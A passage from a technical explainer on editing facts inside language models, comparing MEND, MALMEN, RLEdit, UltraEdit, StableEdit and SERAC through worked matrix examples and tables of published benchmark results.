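If we replace the input factor with $\tilde u = (1, 0)$ and keep the error factor, the output for $(1, 2)$ moves by $(-0.5, 1)$, in the same direction as before but a fifth as far. The output for $(0, 1)$ does not move. Raising the step size to 5 would restore the full change to Edit A's output and still leave the unrelated one unchanged. We chose these factors by hand, but MEND has to learn from its examples which inputs tend to come from unrelated questions.

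A near miss is harder to protect. Suppose it produces the input $(1, 1.9)$, almost the same as Edit A's $(1, 2)$. The factor $(1, 0)$ moves both outputs equally. The factor $(-1.9, 1)$ would leave the near miss alone, but its product with Edit A's input is only 0.1, while its product with the unrelated input $(0, 1)$ is 1. The unrelated output would therefore move ten times as far as the edited one.

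This may be part of why MEND's edits spread to similar questions. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model to name Michael Jackson as the artist who recorded *Thriller*, the model also attributed AC/DC's *Back in Black* to him, though it still credited Pink Floyd with *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Edits can also spread too little. A model edited to change its answer about who designed the Burj Khalifa gave the new answer to "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

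Next, we add Edit B, with input factor $(0.6, 0.8)$ and error factor $(-1, 1)$. We assume that $(0.6, 0.8)$ is also the layer's actual input for that question. When MEND makes several edits at once, it adds their changes together. With a step size of 1 for both edits, the outputs change as follows.

| Input | Change from Edit A | Change from Edit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A's question, (1, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | (2.2, −2.2) | (1.7, −1.2) |
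| Edit B's question, (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.6) | (1, −1) | (0.7, −0.4) |
| Unrelated question, (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.8) |

Edit B outweighs Edit A, so Edit A's output now moves in the wrong direction. Edit B's output moves in the same direction as before but less far, and the unrelated output now moves too. A different step size would not help, because it would multiply every number in the table by the same factor.

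The two edits are compatible, though. Adding the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3.25 \\ -7 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

to $W$ moves Edit A's output by exactly $(-0.5, 1)$ and Edit B's by exactly $(1, -1)$. It also moves the output for $(0, 1)$ by $(-3.25, 4)$, because two edits use up all the freedom that a matrix with two inputs has. A real layer has thousands of inputs and much more room, so interference between a few hundred edits comes largely from adding up changes that were designed separately.

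### Results on single edits

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest public models of 2021. They edited only MLP weights, in the last three blocks of the GPT models and in the last two blocks of both the encoder and the decoder of the T5 models. The table shows edit success.

| Base model | Task | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEND on attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | Continuing a passage | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
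| GPT-J (6 billion) | Continuing a passage | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | Answering questions | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | Answering questions | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

MEND did best on all four models, but it beat fine-tuning by only two points on the largest. It had a clearer advantage in preserving performance on other text, raising GPT-J's perplexity by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

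The passage task was a fairly easy test of generality. Each edit was meant to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens, and the "rephrasing" was the same passage with up to half of the text removed from the start.

In their ablations, Mitchell and colleagues removed or changed one part of MEND at a time, using two much smaller models: distilGPT-2 for passages and BART-base for questions.

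| Version of MEND | Edit success, passages | Rise in perplexity | Edit success, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 |
| Separate network for every layer | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 |
| No rescaling of inputs | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| Random starting weights | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| New input factor only | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| New error factor only | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
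| Only the shorter of the two factors | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

Rescaling the inputs and starting from the raw gradient are both essential for editing passages. Without rescaling, these edits nearly always failed, and removing either one made training take about ten times as long. Every version scored at least 0.94 on short questions, so testing on those alone could have hidden the problem.

Transforming only the shorter factor lowered the score on passages by six points and more than doubled the rise in perplexity. Mitchell and colleagues still found this version encouraging because it would keep the editor small in models with very wide layers. They expected variants of MEND to work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but this prediction did not cover how many edits a model could take.

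Researchers still use MEND as a point of comparison. For example, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that interpret medical images.

### From one edit to 125

Mitchell and colleagues also tested MEND on batches of questions, using BART-base and training the editor for each batch size. Tan and colleagues later repeated most of the test with their own version. "Accuracy lost" is the fall in accuracy on other questions, in percentage points.

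| Edits at once | Edit success (Mitchell and colleagues) | Accuracy lost | Edit success (Tan and colleagues) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 4.0 |

The 0.89 for 25 edits comes from the original paper's table. The paper's text reports 96% success and an accuracy loss of less than 1%, neither of which matches the table. The table is probably more reliable, since Tan and colleagues also used 0.89 when they compared their results with the original ones.

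The fall to 0.67 partly reflects how Mitchell and colleagues weighted the two losses. They gave $L_{\text{loc}}$ ten times the weight of $L_{\text{e}}$, while Tan and colleagues weighted them equally. With equal weights, the editor's success rate on 125 edits was 0.91, but the model lost 4 points of accuracy on other questions instead of 1.2. At least up to 125 edits, one can therefore choose whether a large batch causes more failed edits or more errors on other questions, but the damage still grows with the batch.

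### Interference between summed changes

Adding up changes works well in ordinary training, where the average gradient over a batch is a fair estimate of the average over all the data. Tan and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to MEND, because its outputs are no longer gradients. They also note that large changes for different edits can counteract each other, which they call a cancellation effect. Training on whole batches can't fully solve the problem, because the network transforms each token without any information about the other edits and so can't adjust one edit's change to allow for another's.

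To measure how much this matters, Tan and colleagues kept the editor's architecture the same and compared two ways of combining 512 edits. The first adds the changes together, as MEND does. The second, used in their method MALMEN, solves for a single change that comes as close as possible to the intended effect of every edit. GPT-2 gave the new answer to 52.2% of the edited questions when the changes were added, and to 99.7% with the single change. On a BERT fact-checker, using the single change instead of adding raised edit success from 79.1% to 93.0% and accuracy on unrelated claims from 72.9% to 89.5%.

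For each edit, they also measured how far the combined change missed its target, as a fraction of the intended change. In the two-by-two example, this error is about 2.8 for Edit A and 0.5 for Edit B. In GPT-2, the error grew with the number of edits under both approaches but was about a thousand times smaller with the joint solution.

Meng and colleagues had earlier tested MEND with many more edits for their MEMIT paper, applying batches of 1 to 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEND did well with one edit, but its performance was already falling rapidly at six, and it stopped having any effect before 1,000. At 10,000, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 15.7% of cases, compared with 15.2% in the unedited model. The score for neighbouring facts was 83.0%, almost the same as in the unedited model, but only because MEND had barely changed the model.

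After MEND made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the model answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, down from 26.4% before editing.

Tan and colleagues note that MEND had been trained to make single edits, not the batches used in these tests. That probably exaggerated the failure, though it is hard to know by how much. But the collapse can't be due to earlier edits having changed the model MEND was trained to edit, because each batch started from the unedited model and all the gradients came from its original weights.

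### Outdated weights

That second problem does arise in sequential editing. MEND trains on gradients from the original weights, but after an edit, the same question produces different inputs and errors throughout the edited layers. The means and variances used for rescaling also come from the unedited model. The new gradient reflects earlier edits, but the editor has never learned how to respond to an edited model.

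An edit can still work after one earlier edit. In one demonstration, Mitchell and colleagues updated a small T5 model's answer for the prime minister of India and then its answer for the prime minister of the UK. Both edits worked, and the model also gave the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?"

MEND has performed very badly on longer sequences of edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to make 100 to 1,000 edits in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its reliability was 0.000 for every combination of batch size and number of edits. They name the model as Llama-3-8B, although elsewhere in the paper they exclude MEND as incompatible with that model. The finding holds either way, because MEND's reliability was also zero on all three of their test sets after 1,000 edits made one at a time to Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. Locality was at or near zero, so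 the edits had ruined the models' other answers too. For single zsRE edits on the same two models, MEND's reliability had been 0.97 and 0.98 by the usual measure, though much lower under the stricter test that is the paper's main subject. MEND also scored close to zero in the RECIPE comparison by Chen and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues blame the outdated weights, and their results give this some support. They made a hundred edits in batches of 16, which took only seven updates, but none of the edits survived. In the original batch test, 125 edits made together still had a success rate of 0.67. Interference alone would not obviously produce such a large gap, although the tests used different models and Mitchell and colleagues had trained their editor for the larger batch.

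In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining the editor as the model changes fixes the problem, as it should if outdated weights were the whole explanation. They made 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20, once with an ordinary MEND and once with a MEND retrained for each new round of editing. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded, measured after the last batch. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

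| Base model | zsRE, MEND | zsRE, retrained MEND | FEVER, MEND | FEVER, retrained MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 8.8 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retraining made little difference. Gemma's 50.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored below 1% on unrelated facts. With only two possible labels, a model that always gave the same one could also get about half of the edits right.

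The retraining may have been too brief to be a fair test. Li and colleagues report an average of 6.1 seconds per FEVER edit for the retrained version, including training, or about two minutes per batch. Mitchell and colleagues allowed up to a day to train MEND once. But longer retraining would still leave two problems. Neither of MEND's losses includes earlier edits, so nothing stops a new edit from erasing them. $L_{\text{loc}}$ also compares the model just before an edit with the model just after it, so if the model is already damaged, an editor retrained with this loss learns to preserve the damage.

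Li and colleagues nevertheless say that editors of this kind tend to fail after around 100 sequential edits because they are mismatched with the changing weights. Their remedy is to train on whole sequences of edits and include earlier edits in the loss. *ManiEdit* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty with continual edits to hypernetworks staying frozen after training. The retraining results suggest that unfreezing the hypernetwork is not enough if it keeps adding changes that ignore earlier edits.

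## Learned weight changes for thousands of edits

MEND breaks down over many edits for two reasons. It adds together weight changes it computed separately, and its editor network was trained to edit only the original model. MALMEN (Massive Language Model Editing Network) addresses the first problem and RLEdit the second. Both keep MEND's small editor network.

### One change for a whole batch

Suppose a batch of edits contains $n$ tokens. For token $j$, an edited layer with weights $W$ receives the input vector $u_j$, and the editor network proposes a weight change $S_j$. On its own, $S_j$ would move the layer's output for that token by

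$$d_j = S_j u_j.$$

MEND would add up all the $S_j$. MALMEN keeps only the targets $d_j$ and computes a single matrix $S$ that changes each token's output by roughly its $d_j$.

Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the inputs $u_j$, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the targets $d_j$. The columns of $SU$ are then the movements that $S$ actually produces, so the aim is $SU \approx D$. Tan and colleagues choose the $S$ that minimises

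$$\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2.$$

The first term is the total squared error over all the tokens. The second penalises large weight changes, and training sets its strength $\lambda$ separately for each layer. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $S$ is zero:

$$2(SU - D)U^{T} + 2\lambda S = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $S$ gives $S(UU^{T} + \lambda I) = DU^{T}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of the bracket gives

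$$S^* = DU^{T}(UU^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The factor $DU^{T}$ is still a sum of outer products, one for each token. The inverse corrects that sum for overlap between the inputs, which $UU^{T}$ measures.

In the two-by-two example above, adding the changes for Edits A and B moved Edit A's output in the wrong direction. The formula for $S^*$ gives these movements instead:

| $\lambda$ | Edit A's output, target (−0.5, 1) | Edit B's output, target (1, −1) | Unrelated output, ideally (0, 0) |
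|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 1) | (1, −1) | (−3.25, 4) |
| 0.01 | (−0.38, 0.85) | (0.72, −0.67) | (−2.37, 2.96) |
| 0.1 | (−0.14, 0.57) | (0.19, −0.05) | (−0.70, 0.99) |

With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the exact solution from that example. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 cuts the unrelated output's movement by more than three quarters but leaves both edits well short of their targets. The formula has no term for unrelated questions, so it can protect them only by keeping $S$ small. Any better protection has to come from the editor network, which trains on the same kinds of loss as MEND and can learn to set less harmful targets.

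The calculation also needs the penalty to work. In BERT-base, the edited layers have 3,072 inputs, but a batch of 512 edits supplies only 512 input vectors, so $UU^{T}$ has no inverse. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, training on BERT-base stopped with an error, and none of the 512 edits to GPT-2 succeeded.

MALMEN's formula closely resembles MEMIT's, but it uses $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$, MEMIT's statistics on ordinary text. MEMIT therefore gives more protection to the kinds of input that occur often, while MALMEN treats every direction alike. MEMIT has to search for each fact's target separately, whereas MALMEN's trained network produces its targets in one pass.

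### Splitting the backward pass

To learn how to edit in large batches, MALMEN has to train on large batches, and this takes a lot of memory. Ordinary backpropagation would run from the loss through the edited language model and on into the editor network in one pass. That would mean storing the editor network's intermediate values for every token in every edited layer. MALMEN divides the work at the edited weights:

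1. It runs the edits through the base model and stores the input and error vectors.
2. It runs the editor network on those vectors without keeping intermediate values, then computes $S^*$ and the edited weights.
3. It runs the rephrasings and unrelated questions through the edited model in small groups. Over these groups it adds up $G$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited weights.
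4. It converts $G$ into a gradient for each target, using $\partial L/\partial d_j = G\,(UU^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1}u_j$.
5. It runs the editor network a second time, again in small groups, and backpropagates from the targets into the network's parameters.

$G$ is the same size as the weight matrix regardless of the number of edits, and the intermediate values from step 5 need to stay in memory for only one group at a time. The resulting gradient is identical to that of a single long pass. In a test on GPT-2, the single pass soon ran out of GPU memory as the batch grew, while MALMEN's memory use rose slowly up to 8,192 edits.

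Tan and colleagues tested MALMEN with up to 16,384 edits on T5-XL and GPT-J. After 8,192 zsRE edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 99.7% of the edited questions and 92.8% of the rephrasings. With MALMEN, its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed within two percentage points of that achieved with the best method at every batch size. On GPT-J, MALMEN could make over a hundred times as many edits as MEND with similar results.

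It also saved more time in editing than its training took, which MEND never does on a single model. With training included, it made 16,384 edits to GPT-J on one A100 in 12.25 hours, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours.

MALMEN's mistakes usually affect only a token or two. After editing, T5-XL dated the launch of the satellite Kosmos 611 to 28 September 1973 instead of 28 November. Some of its answers to unrelated questions changed in the same way. "New York City" became "San York City", and "AC/DC" became "Michael/DC".

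MALMEN applied all these edits to the unedited model in one batch. $U$ contains no inputs from earlier batches, so the formula does not prevent a second batch from undoing the first. Li and colleagues ran MALMEN on the test of 8,000 successive zsRE edits that MEND had failed. Its final success rate was 9.9% on LLaMA-3-8B, 46.6% on Gemma-2-9B and zero on Mistral-7B. Retraining MALMEN every three batches raised the rate only to 12.2% on LLaMA-3-8B and 57.0% on Gemma-2-9B.

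DAFNet, which adds a network that lets the edits in a sequence influence one another, did no better overall, at 22.0%, 5.9% and 1.3%.

### Training on whole sequences

RLEdit trains its editor network on long sequences of edits, so the network learns to edit models it has already changed. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in a changing environment and is trained to increase its total reward.

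| Term | Meaning in RLEdit |
|---|---|
| Agent | The editor network |
| State | The model's current weights and the next batch of edits, which reach the network as a gradient |
| Action | The weight change |
| Reward | Minus the loss after the change |
| Episode | A whole sequence of batches |

For step $t$, let $L_i$ be the current model's loss on batch $i$, combining a term for the new answers with a term for unrelated questions. If $\Delta_t$ is the weight change, the reward is

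$$r_t = -\Big(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\mu^{\,t-i}L_i + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big).$$

The sum covers earlier edits. Li and colleagues set $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.95$, so the loss includes the ten previous batches, and the oldest has 60% of the weight of the current batch. Together, the ten have about 7.6 times the weight of the current batch. The last term discourages large changes.

The reward term for unrelated questions compares the current model with the original one. An editor that leaves earlier damage unrepaired, as a retrained MEND can, therefore keeps losing reward.

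RLEdit adds up the rewards over the whole sequence of edits before it adjusts the network. Its reward is a loss that it can differentiate, so it can backpropagate instead of discovering by trial and error which actions bring rewards, as many reinforcement learning methods must. In practice, its training is close to ordinary gradient descent on a loss that covers a sequence of edits instead of one.

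In the longest test, Llama-3-8B received 20,000 edits in 200 batches of 100. After the last batch, the model gave the new answer to 91.4% of the edited zsRE questions and 89.9% of the rephrasings. On FEVER, the figures were 94.0% and 90.7%. AlphaEdit, the strongest locate-and-edit method in the comparison, scored 77.7% and 70.0% on zsRE, and MEMIT scored zero.

RLEdit took 0.17 seconds per edit. In the 8,000-edit test, the average, which explicitly includes training, was 0.22 seconds per edit, or about half an hour in total.

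RLEdit did less well on CounterFact. After 2,000 edits to the same model, it made the new answer more probable than the old one for 91.8% of edited statements but only 62.4% of rephrasings. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% and 94.2%. Guessing would score about 50% on this measure, so RLEdit's edits carried over poorly to new wordings. The CounterFact tests stopped at 10,000 edits because RLEdit needed the other half of the dataset for training.

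Li and colleagues removed one component of RLEdit at a time in runs of 2,000 edits, on three models and three datasets. Removing training on sequences, which gives the editor practice on a changing model, lowered the success rate by between 33 and 95 percentage points. Removing the loss on earlier batches, which has the editor explicitly revise old edits, lowered it by at most 2.1 points. They credit that loss with keeping RLEdit effective beyond 10,000 edits, but these runs were too short to test this.

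Training RLEdit used a great deal of memory with very large batches. With very frequent small batches, training became unstable and often failed to converge, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to correct facts one at a time as they change.

### Choosing layers and taking more steps

RLEdit changes the same layers for every edit. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that chooses which layers to change. This network receives the gradient factors from all the candidate layers, scores each layer and selects the highest-scoring ones. An editor network like RLEdit's then computes changes for those layers only.

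The selecting network's reward is the editor's reward for changing only the chosen layers minus its reward for changing all the layers, so it is positive only if editing fewer layers gives a better result. Selecting a layer is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so during backpropagation HiEdit treats the choice as if it were the underlying score.

HiEdit improved on RLEdit by an average of 8.48% while changing half as many layers per edit. Wang and colleagues based HiEdit on the idea that different facts are stored in different layers. Causal tracing has a poor record of showing which layer to edit, but HiEdit does not depend on it because its layer-selecting network learns from the results of edits. The design looks like a step back from RLEdit in one respect, because its loss on unrelated questions compares the model with its state just before the latest change and so does not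 penalise damage from earlier edits.

EMSEdit changes a different part of the procedure and takes several steps for each edit, where MEND takes one.

### Editing without the training

In *ULTRAEDIT*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed edit training and still made a million edits in sequence. For each edit, UltraEdit does the following in every layer it changes.

1. It takes the layer's input $h$ and the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output, at the position of the answer.
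2. It updates a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of $h$ and $v$, covering all the edits so far.
3. It subtracts the mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which gives $\tilde h$ and $\tilde v$.
4. It sets the target movement of the output to $-\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde v$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size.

It then finds one weight change for the whole batch with the same regularised least-squares formula as MALMEN, taking $\lambda = 1$.

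UltraEdit is very nearly MALMEN with an untrained network. Such a network would return its rescaled inputs, so the target would be $-\alpha\,(\tilde h \cdot h)\,\tilde v$, where $\alpha$ is MALMEN's step size. UltraEdit's target differs only in the number that multiplies $\tilde v$. When Gu and colleagues used $\tilde h \cdot h$ in UltraEdit instead, the average success rate on 20,000 zsRE edits over three models fell from 84.5% to 74.3%, which is still far above what the trained MALMEN achieves when edits are made in sequence.

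They also tested the normalisation, and two of the results need careful reading:

| Version of UltraEdit | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 84.5% | 80.2% | 41.3% |
| No normalisation | 36.2% | 35.3% | 38.1% |
| Statistics fixed instead of updated | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The low scores without normalisation are close to those of the unedited models, which average 36.1%, 35.3% and 38.1% on the same questions, so the edits had almost no effect. This is probably because Gu and colleagues chose a step size of one millionth to suit normalised gradients, and raw gradients are far smaller. The experiment does not test whether UltraEdit could work without normalisation if the step were larger.

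Keeping the statistics fixed ruined the models, because the gradients change as the model changes and the old statistics then rescale them wrongly. MEND also uses fixed statistics, so it has the same weakness.

### Why more edits can bring more stability

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that earlier edits made later ones work better, not worse as one might expect, in editors that keep updating their statistics. They tested this by making the second half of a sequence of edits twice, once after the first half and once on a fresh model.

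Their explanation starts by splitting an edit's gradient into two parts:

$$v = \mu_t + \zeta.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average gradient over all possible edits to the current model, and $\zeta$ is the part specific to this edit. Normalisation subtracts $m_t$, a running estimate of $\mu_t$. Any error in the estimate, $\mu_t - m_t$, remains in every edit and pushes them all in the same direction.

Errors of this kind add up quickly. If 200 weight changes of equal size all point in the same direction, they move the weights 200 times as far as one change, compared with typically only about 14 times as far (the square root of 200) if their directions are unrelated.

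After each batch of $n$ edits, which brings the total to $N_t$, the estimate becomes

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n}{N_t}\,(\bar v_t - m_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the batch's average gradient. More edits mean more data, so the estimate improves and the shared push shrinks. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected size of each weight change then stays within a fixed limit, and that changes for unrelated edits become close to perpendicular on average. Limited changes should in turn keep the model's gradients from shifting quickly, which keeps the estimate accurate.

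The proof does not fully resolve this circularity, because it assumes that the true average moves less and less at each step, with the movement shrinking faster than $1/t$. A fixed limit on the size of the weight changes does not guarantee this. Nobody can observe the true average directly, so Ma and colleagues measured how far the running estimates moved and found that the movement soon became small. But the formula multiplies each movement of the mean by $n/N_t$, which falls from 1 at the first batch to 1/200 at the two-hundredth, so the estimate would settle even if the true average kept drifting. The proof also assumes that all edits come from one fixed distribution, whereas real corrections may arrive in clusters on one subject.

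Direct measurements of the weight changes give better support. Across 20,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, Ma and colleagues found that consecutive changes stayed almost perpendicular when the editor used normalisation, but not when normalisation was removed.

They extend the result to editors that pass the normalised gradients through a shallow hypernetwork, as RLEdit does, provided the network is Lipschitz continuous. This means that the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Small networks of the usual kind meet this condition, but the fixed multiple can be large. Ma and colleagues count MALMEN among the editors with this normalisation. It also has a shallow network and the least-squares step, yet it fails in long sequences of edits. The extension shows that a hypernetwork can be compatible with stability, but a badly matched one can still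 ruin the model.

Ma and colleagues built StableEdit by adding a warm-up and full whitening to UltraEdit. The warm-up uses 2,000 edits, or 20,000 for the longest runs, so that the statistics are reliable before the real edits begin. Full whitening rescales each entry of the gradient and also removes correlations between entries.

StableEdit's success rate was 78.9% on 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata. The rate fell to 77.0% without the warm-up and to 75.1% without whitening.

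StableEdit's warm-up resembles edit training because it makes example edits before the real ones, but it falls outside the definition used here. It carries over only statistics and the weight changes themselves, and it has no objective for scoring the results of the example edits. The examples don't have to be on the same subject as the real edits. Warming up on medical facts changed Mistral-7B's scores on zsRE and FEVER by an average of only 0.43 percentage points.

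### Learning compared with normalising

Ma and colleagues compare the editors on 20,000 zsRE edits, made in 200 batches of 100. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers to edited questions, their rephrasings and unrelated questions, in that order. The scores are based on the model's most probable prediction, a measure that has drawn criticism.

| Base model | Unedited | MALMEN | RLEdit | UltraEdit | StableEdit |
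|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.8 / 35.8 / 38.9 | 3.9 / 3.1 / 0.3 | 91.1 / 89.6 / 41.4 | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 | 90.6 / 88.4 / 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 / 33.4 / 38.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 84.7 / 82.8 / 38.3 | 82.0 / 77.1 / 45.5 | 80.4 / 76.7 / 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 / 43.6 / 48.1 | 1.2 / 1.1 / 0.0 | 71.6 / 67.6 / 30.7 | 85.3 / 80.8 / 47.4 | 87.4 / 82.9 / 50.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 27.2 / 26.4 / 27.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 68.5 / 21.8 | 78.0 / 72.4 / 27.1 | 82.1 / 78.4 / 31.5 |

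The table shows that a model can take 20,000 successive edits without any edit training. RLEdit has the best scores on edited questions and rephrasings for Llama-3 and Qwen, by small margins, but it is well behind on Mistral and GPT-J. It also has the lowest accuracy of the three methods on unrelated questions for every model.

The third number in each cell measures accuracy on unrelated questions, not locality. UltraEdit raises Llama-3's score from 38.9 to 49.5, so the edits must have changed some of the model's answers, even if many of the changes were improvements.

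It is harder to tell from the table how much RLEdit's training contributes. RLEdit also normalises gradients, so the comparison is between normalisation with and without a trained network. The editors also change different layers of some models. For zsRE on Mistral, RLEdit edits layers 17 and 18, while UltraEdit edits layers 29 and 30. Li and colleagues report that the choice of layers has a large effect, so RLEdit's deficit of nearly 14 points on Mistral could come from its layers, its network or both.

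The fairest comparison is on Llama-3, where the published settings for RLEdit and UltraEdit on zsRE use the same layers. RLEdit's trained network scores one point higher than UltraEdit on edited questions, about two higher on rephrasings, and eight lower on unrelated questions. MALMEN's 3.9% suggests that training a network only on the unedited model can do much more harm than good. Much of the benefit of RLEdit's sequence training may therefore come from avoiding that harm. The cleanest test would be to replace RLEdit's network with one that returns its input unchanged, keep the layers and the least-squares step the same, and retune the step size.

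RLEdit also has a data advantage, because Gu and colleagues always gave it as many training edits in their experiments as it would later make. For 20,000 edits, it needs 20,000 more examples from the same dataset, each with a rephrasing and an unrelated question. UltraEdit needs no such examples and is faster. On Llama-3, it takes 0.07 seconds per edit, compared with 0.10 for StableEdit with its warm-up and 0.22 for RLEdit.

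All three editors seem able to handle far more than 20,000 edits. Ma and colleagues ran them on Mistral and Llama-3 with 50,000 to 2 million edits, and the scores stayed broadly stable. In a separate test of 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3, StableEdit had a success rate of 72.4% and UltraEdit 69.0%. On Qwen, UltraEdit's performance dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's was much steadier.

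RLEdit's scores vary considerably between papers. After 20,000 FEVER edits to GPT-J, Gu and colleagues measured its success rate at 14.3%, while Ma and colleagues measured 97.3%. For FEVER on Llama-3, both papers give RLEdit scores of 91.38, 89.93 and 41.98. Li and colleagues had published the same three numbers for zsRE, so this is probably a copying error. The 83-point difference on GPT-J is much larger than any gap between RLEdit and UltraEdit in the zsRE table.

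## SERAC: storing edits and deciding which questions they cover

MEND and its successors write every edit into the same weights, so one edit can damage another. SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model) instead keeps edits in a list and sends any query covered by a stored edit to a separate small model. Mitchell and colleagues developed SERAC in 2022, a year after MEND, because they suspected that gradients were a poor starting point for editing. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for one question may carry little information about a distantly related one.

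### The rule for each query

SERAC adds three parts to the base model:

- a list of edits in text form, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Andy Burnham";
- a scope classifier $g(z, x)$, which estimates the probability that edit $z$ covers query $x$;
- a counterfactual model $h(z, x)$, a small language model that reads the edit and the query together and answers as if the edit were true.

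The classifier scores the query against every edit in the list. If $z^*$ is the edit with the highest score and $f_0$ is the base model, the answer is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5,\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the scope classifier rejects a query that an edit covers, the user gets the base model's outdated answer. If it accepts a query that no edit covers, the small model replaces an answer that should have stayed the same. A higher threshold for accepting queries would make the second error rarer and the first more common.

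Mitchell and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the query into separate vectors, $E(z)$ and $E(x)$, and computes

$$g(z, x) = e^{-\|E(z) - E(x)\|^2}.$$

This reaches 0.5 when the distance between the vectors is $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 0.83, so each edit covers every question whose vector falls within a sphere of that radius. The untrained cache described earlier works much the same way, but SERAC trains the vectors so that covered questions fall inside the sphere and others fall outside. SERAC needs to compute each edit's vector only once.

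The slower version is a cross-attention classifier, which reads the edit and the query together and can compare them word by word. It has to run once per stored edit for every query. Mitchell and colleagues used it by default only for fact-checking.

### Training the two networks

The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions. For each edit $z$ in the edit training set, one question $x_{\text{in}}$ lies within its scope and another, $x_{\text{out}}$, lies outside. The loss is

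$$\ell_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}})\big)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss if the edit covers the question, but 2.30 if it doesn't.

The small model trains separately, and only on covered questions. If $y_{\text{in}}$ is the right answer after the edit, its loss is

$$\ell_h = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_h(y_{\text{in}} \mid z, x_{\text{in}}).$$

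Every edit in this training is relevant to its question, so the small model learns to rely on the edit. Mitchell and colleagues designed the training this way because models that retrieve text sometimes ignore it when they answer. But the small model never learns what to do with an irrelevant edit, so it depends on the classifier to filter out such edits.

The classifier also needs difficult examples. Mitchell and colleagues used automatic tools to turn zsRE edits into true-or-false questions and other questions whose answers follow from the edit. For near misses, they sampled from the 100 questions that an off-the-shelf embedding model rated most similar to the edited one, but skipped the top 50, which might have included rephrasings. Skipping these avoided mislabelled examples but probably also removed some of the hardest near misses.

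### Three queries

Suppose the list contains two edits, one making Andy Burnham the UK prime minister and the other making Percy Snow a goaltender. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Query | Score for the Burnham edit | Score for the Snow edit | Which model answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? | 0.97 | 0.01 | Small model | Andy Burnham |
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister. | 0.80 | 0.01 | Small model | False |
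| Who was the UK prime minister in 2025? | 0.30 | 0.01 | Base model | Keir Starmer |

For the rephrased question, the small model only has to copy the answer from the edit. The entailed question takes some reasoning, because the model has to compare the two names to reach "False", which appears nowhere in the edit. The entailed question also looks less like the edited one, so the classifier is more likely to reject it. If it does, the base model would answer "True".

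Conversely, if the near miss's score rose to 0.6, the small model would replace the base model's correct answer, probably with "Andy Burnham".

### Results in 2022

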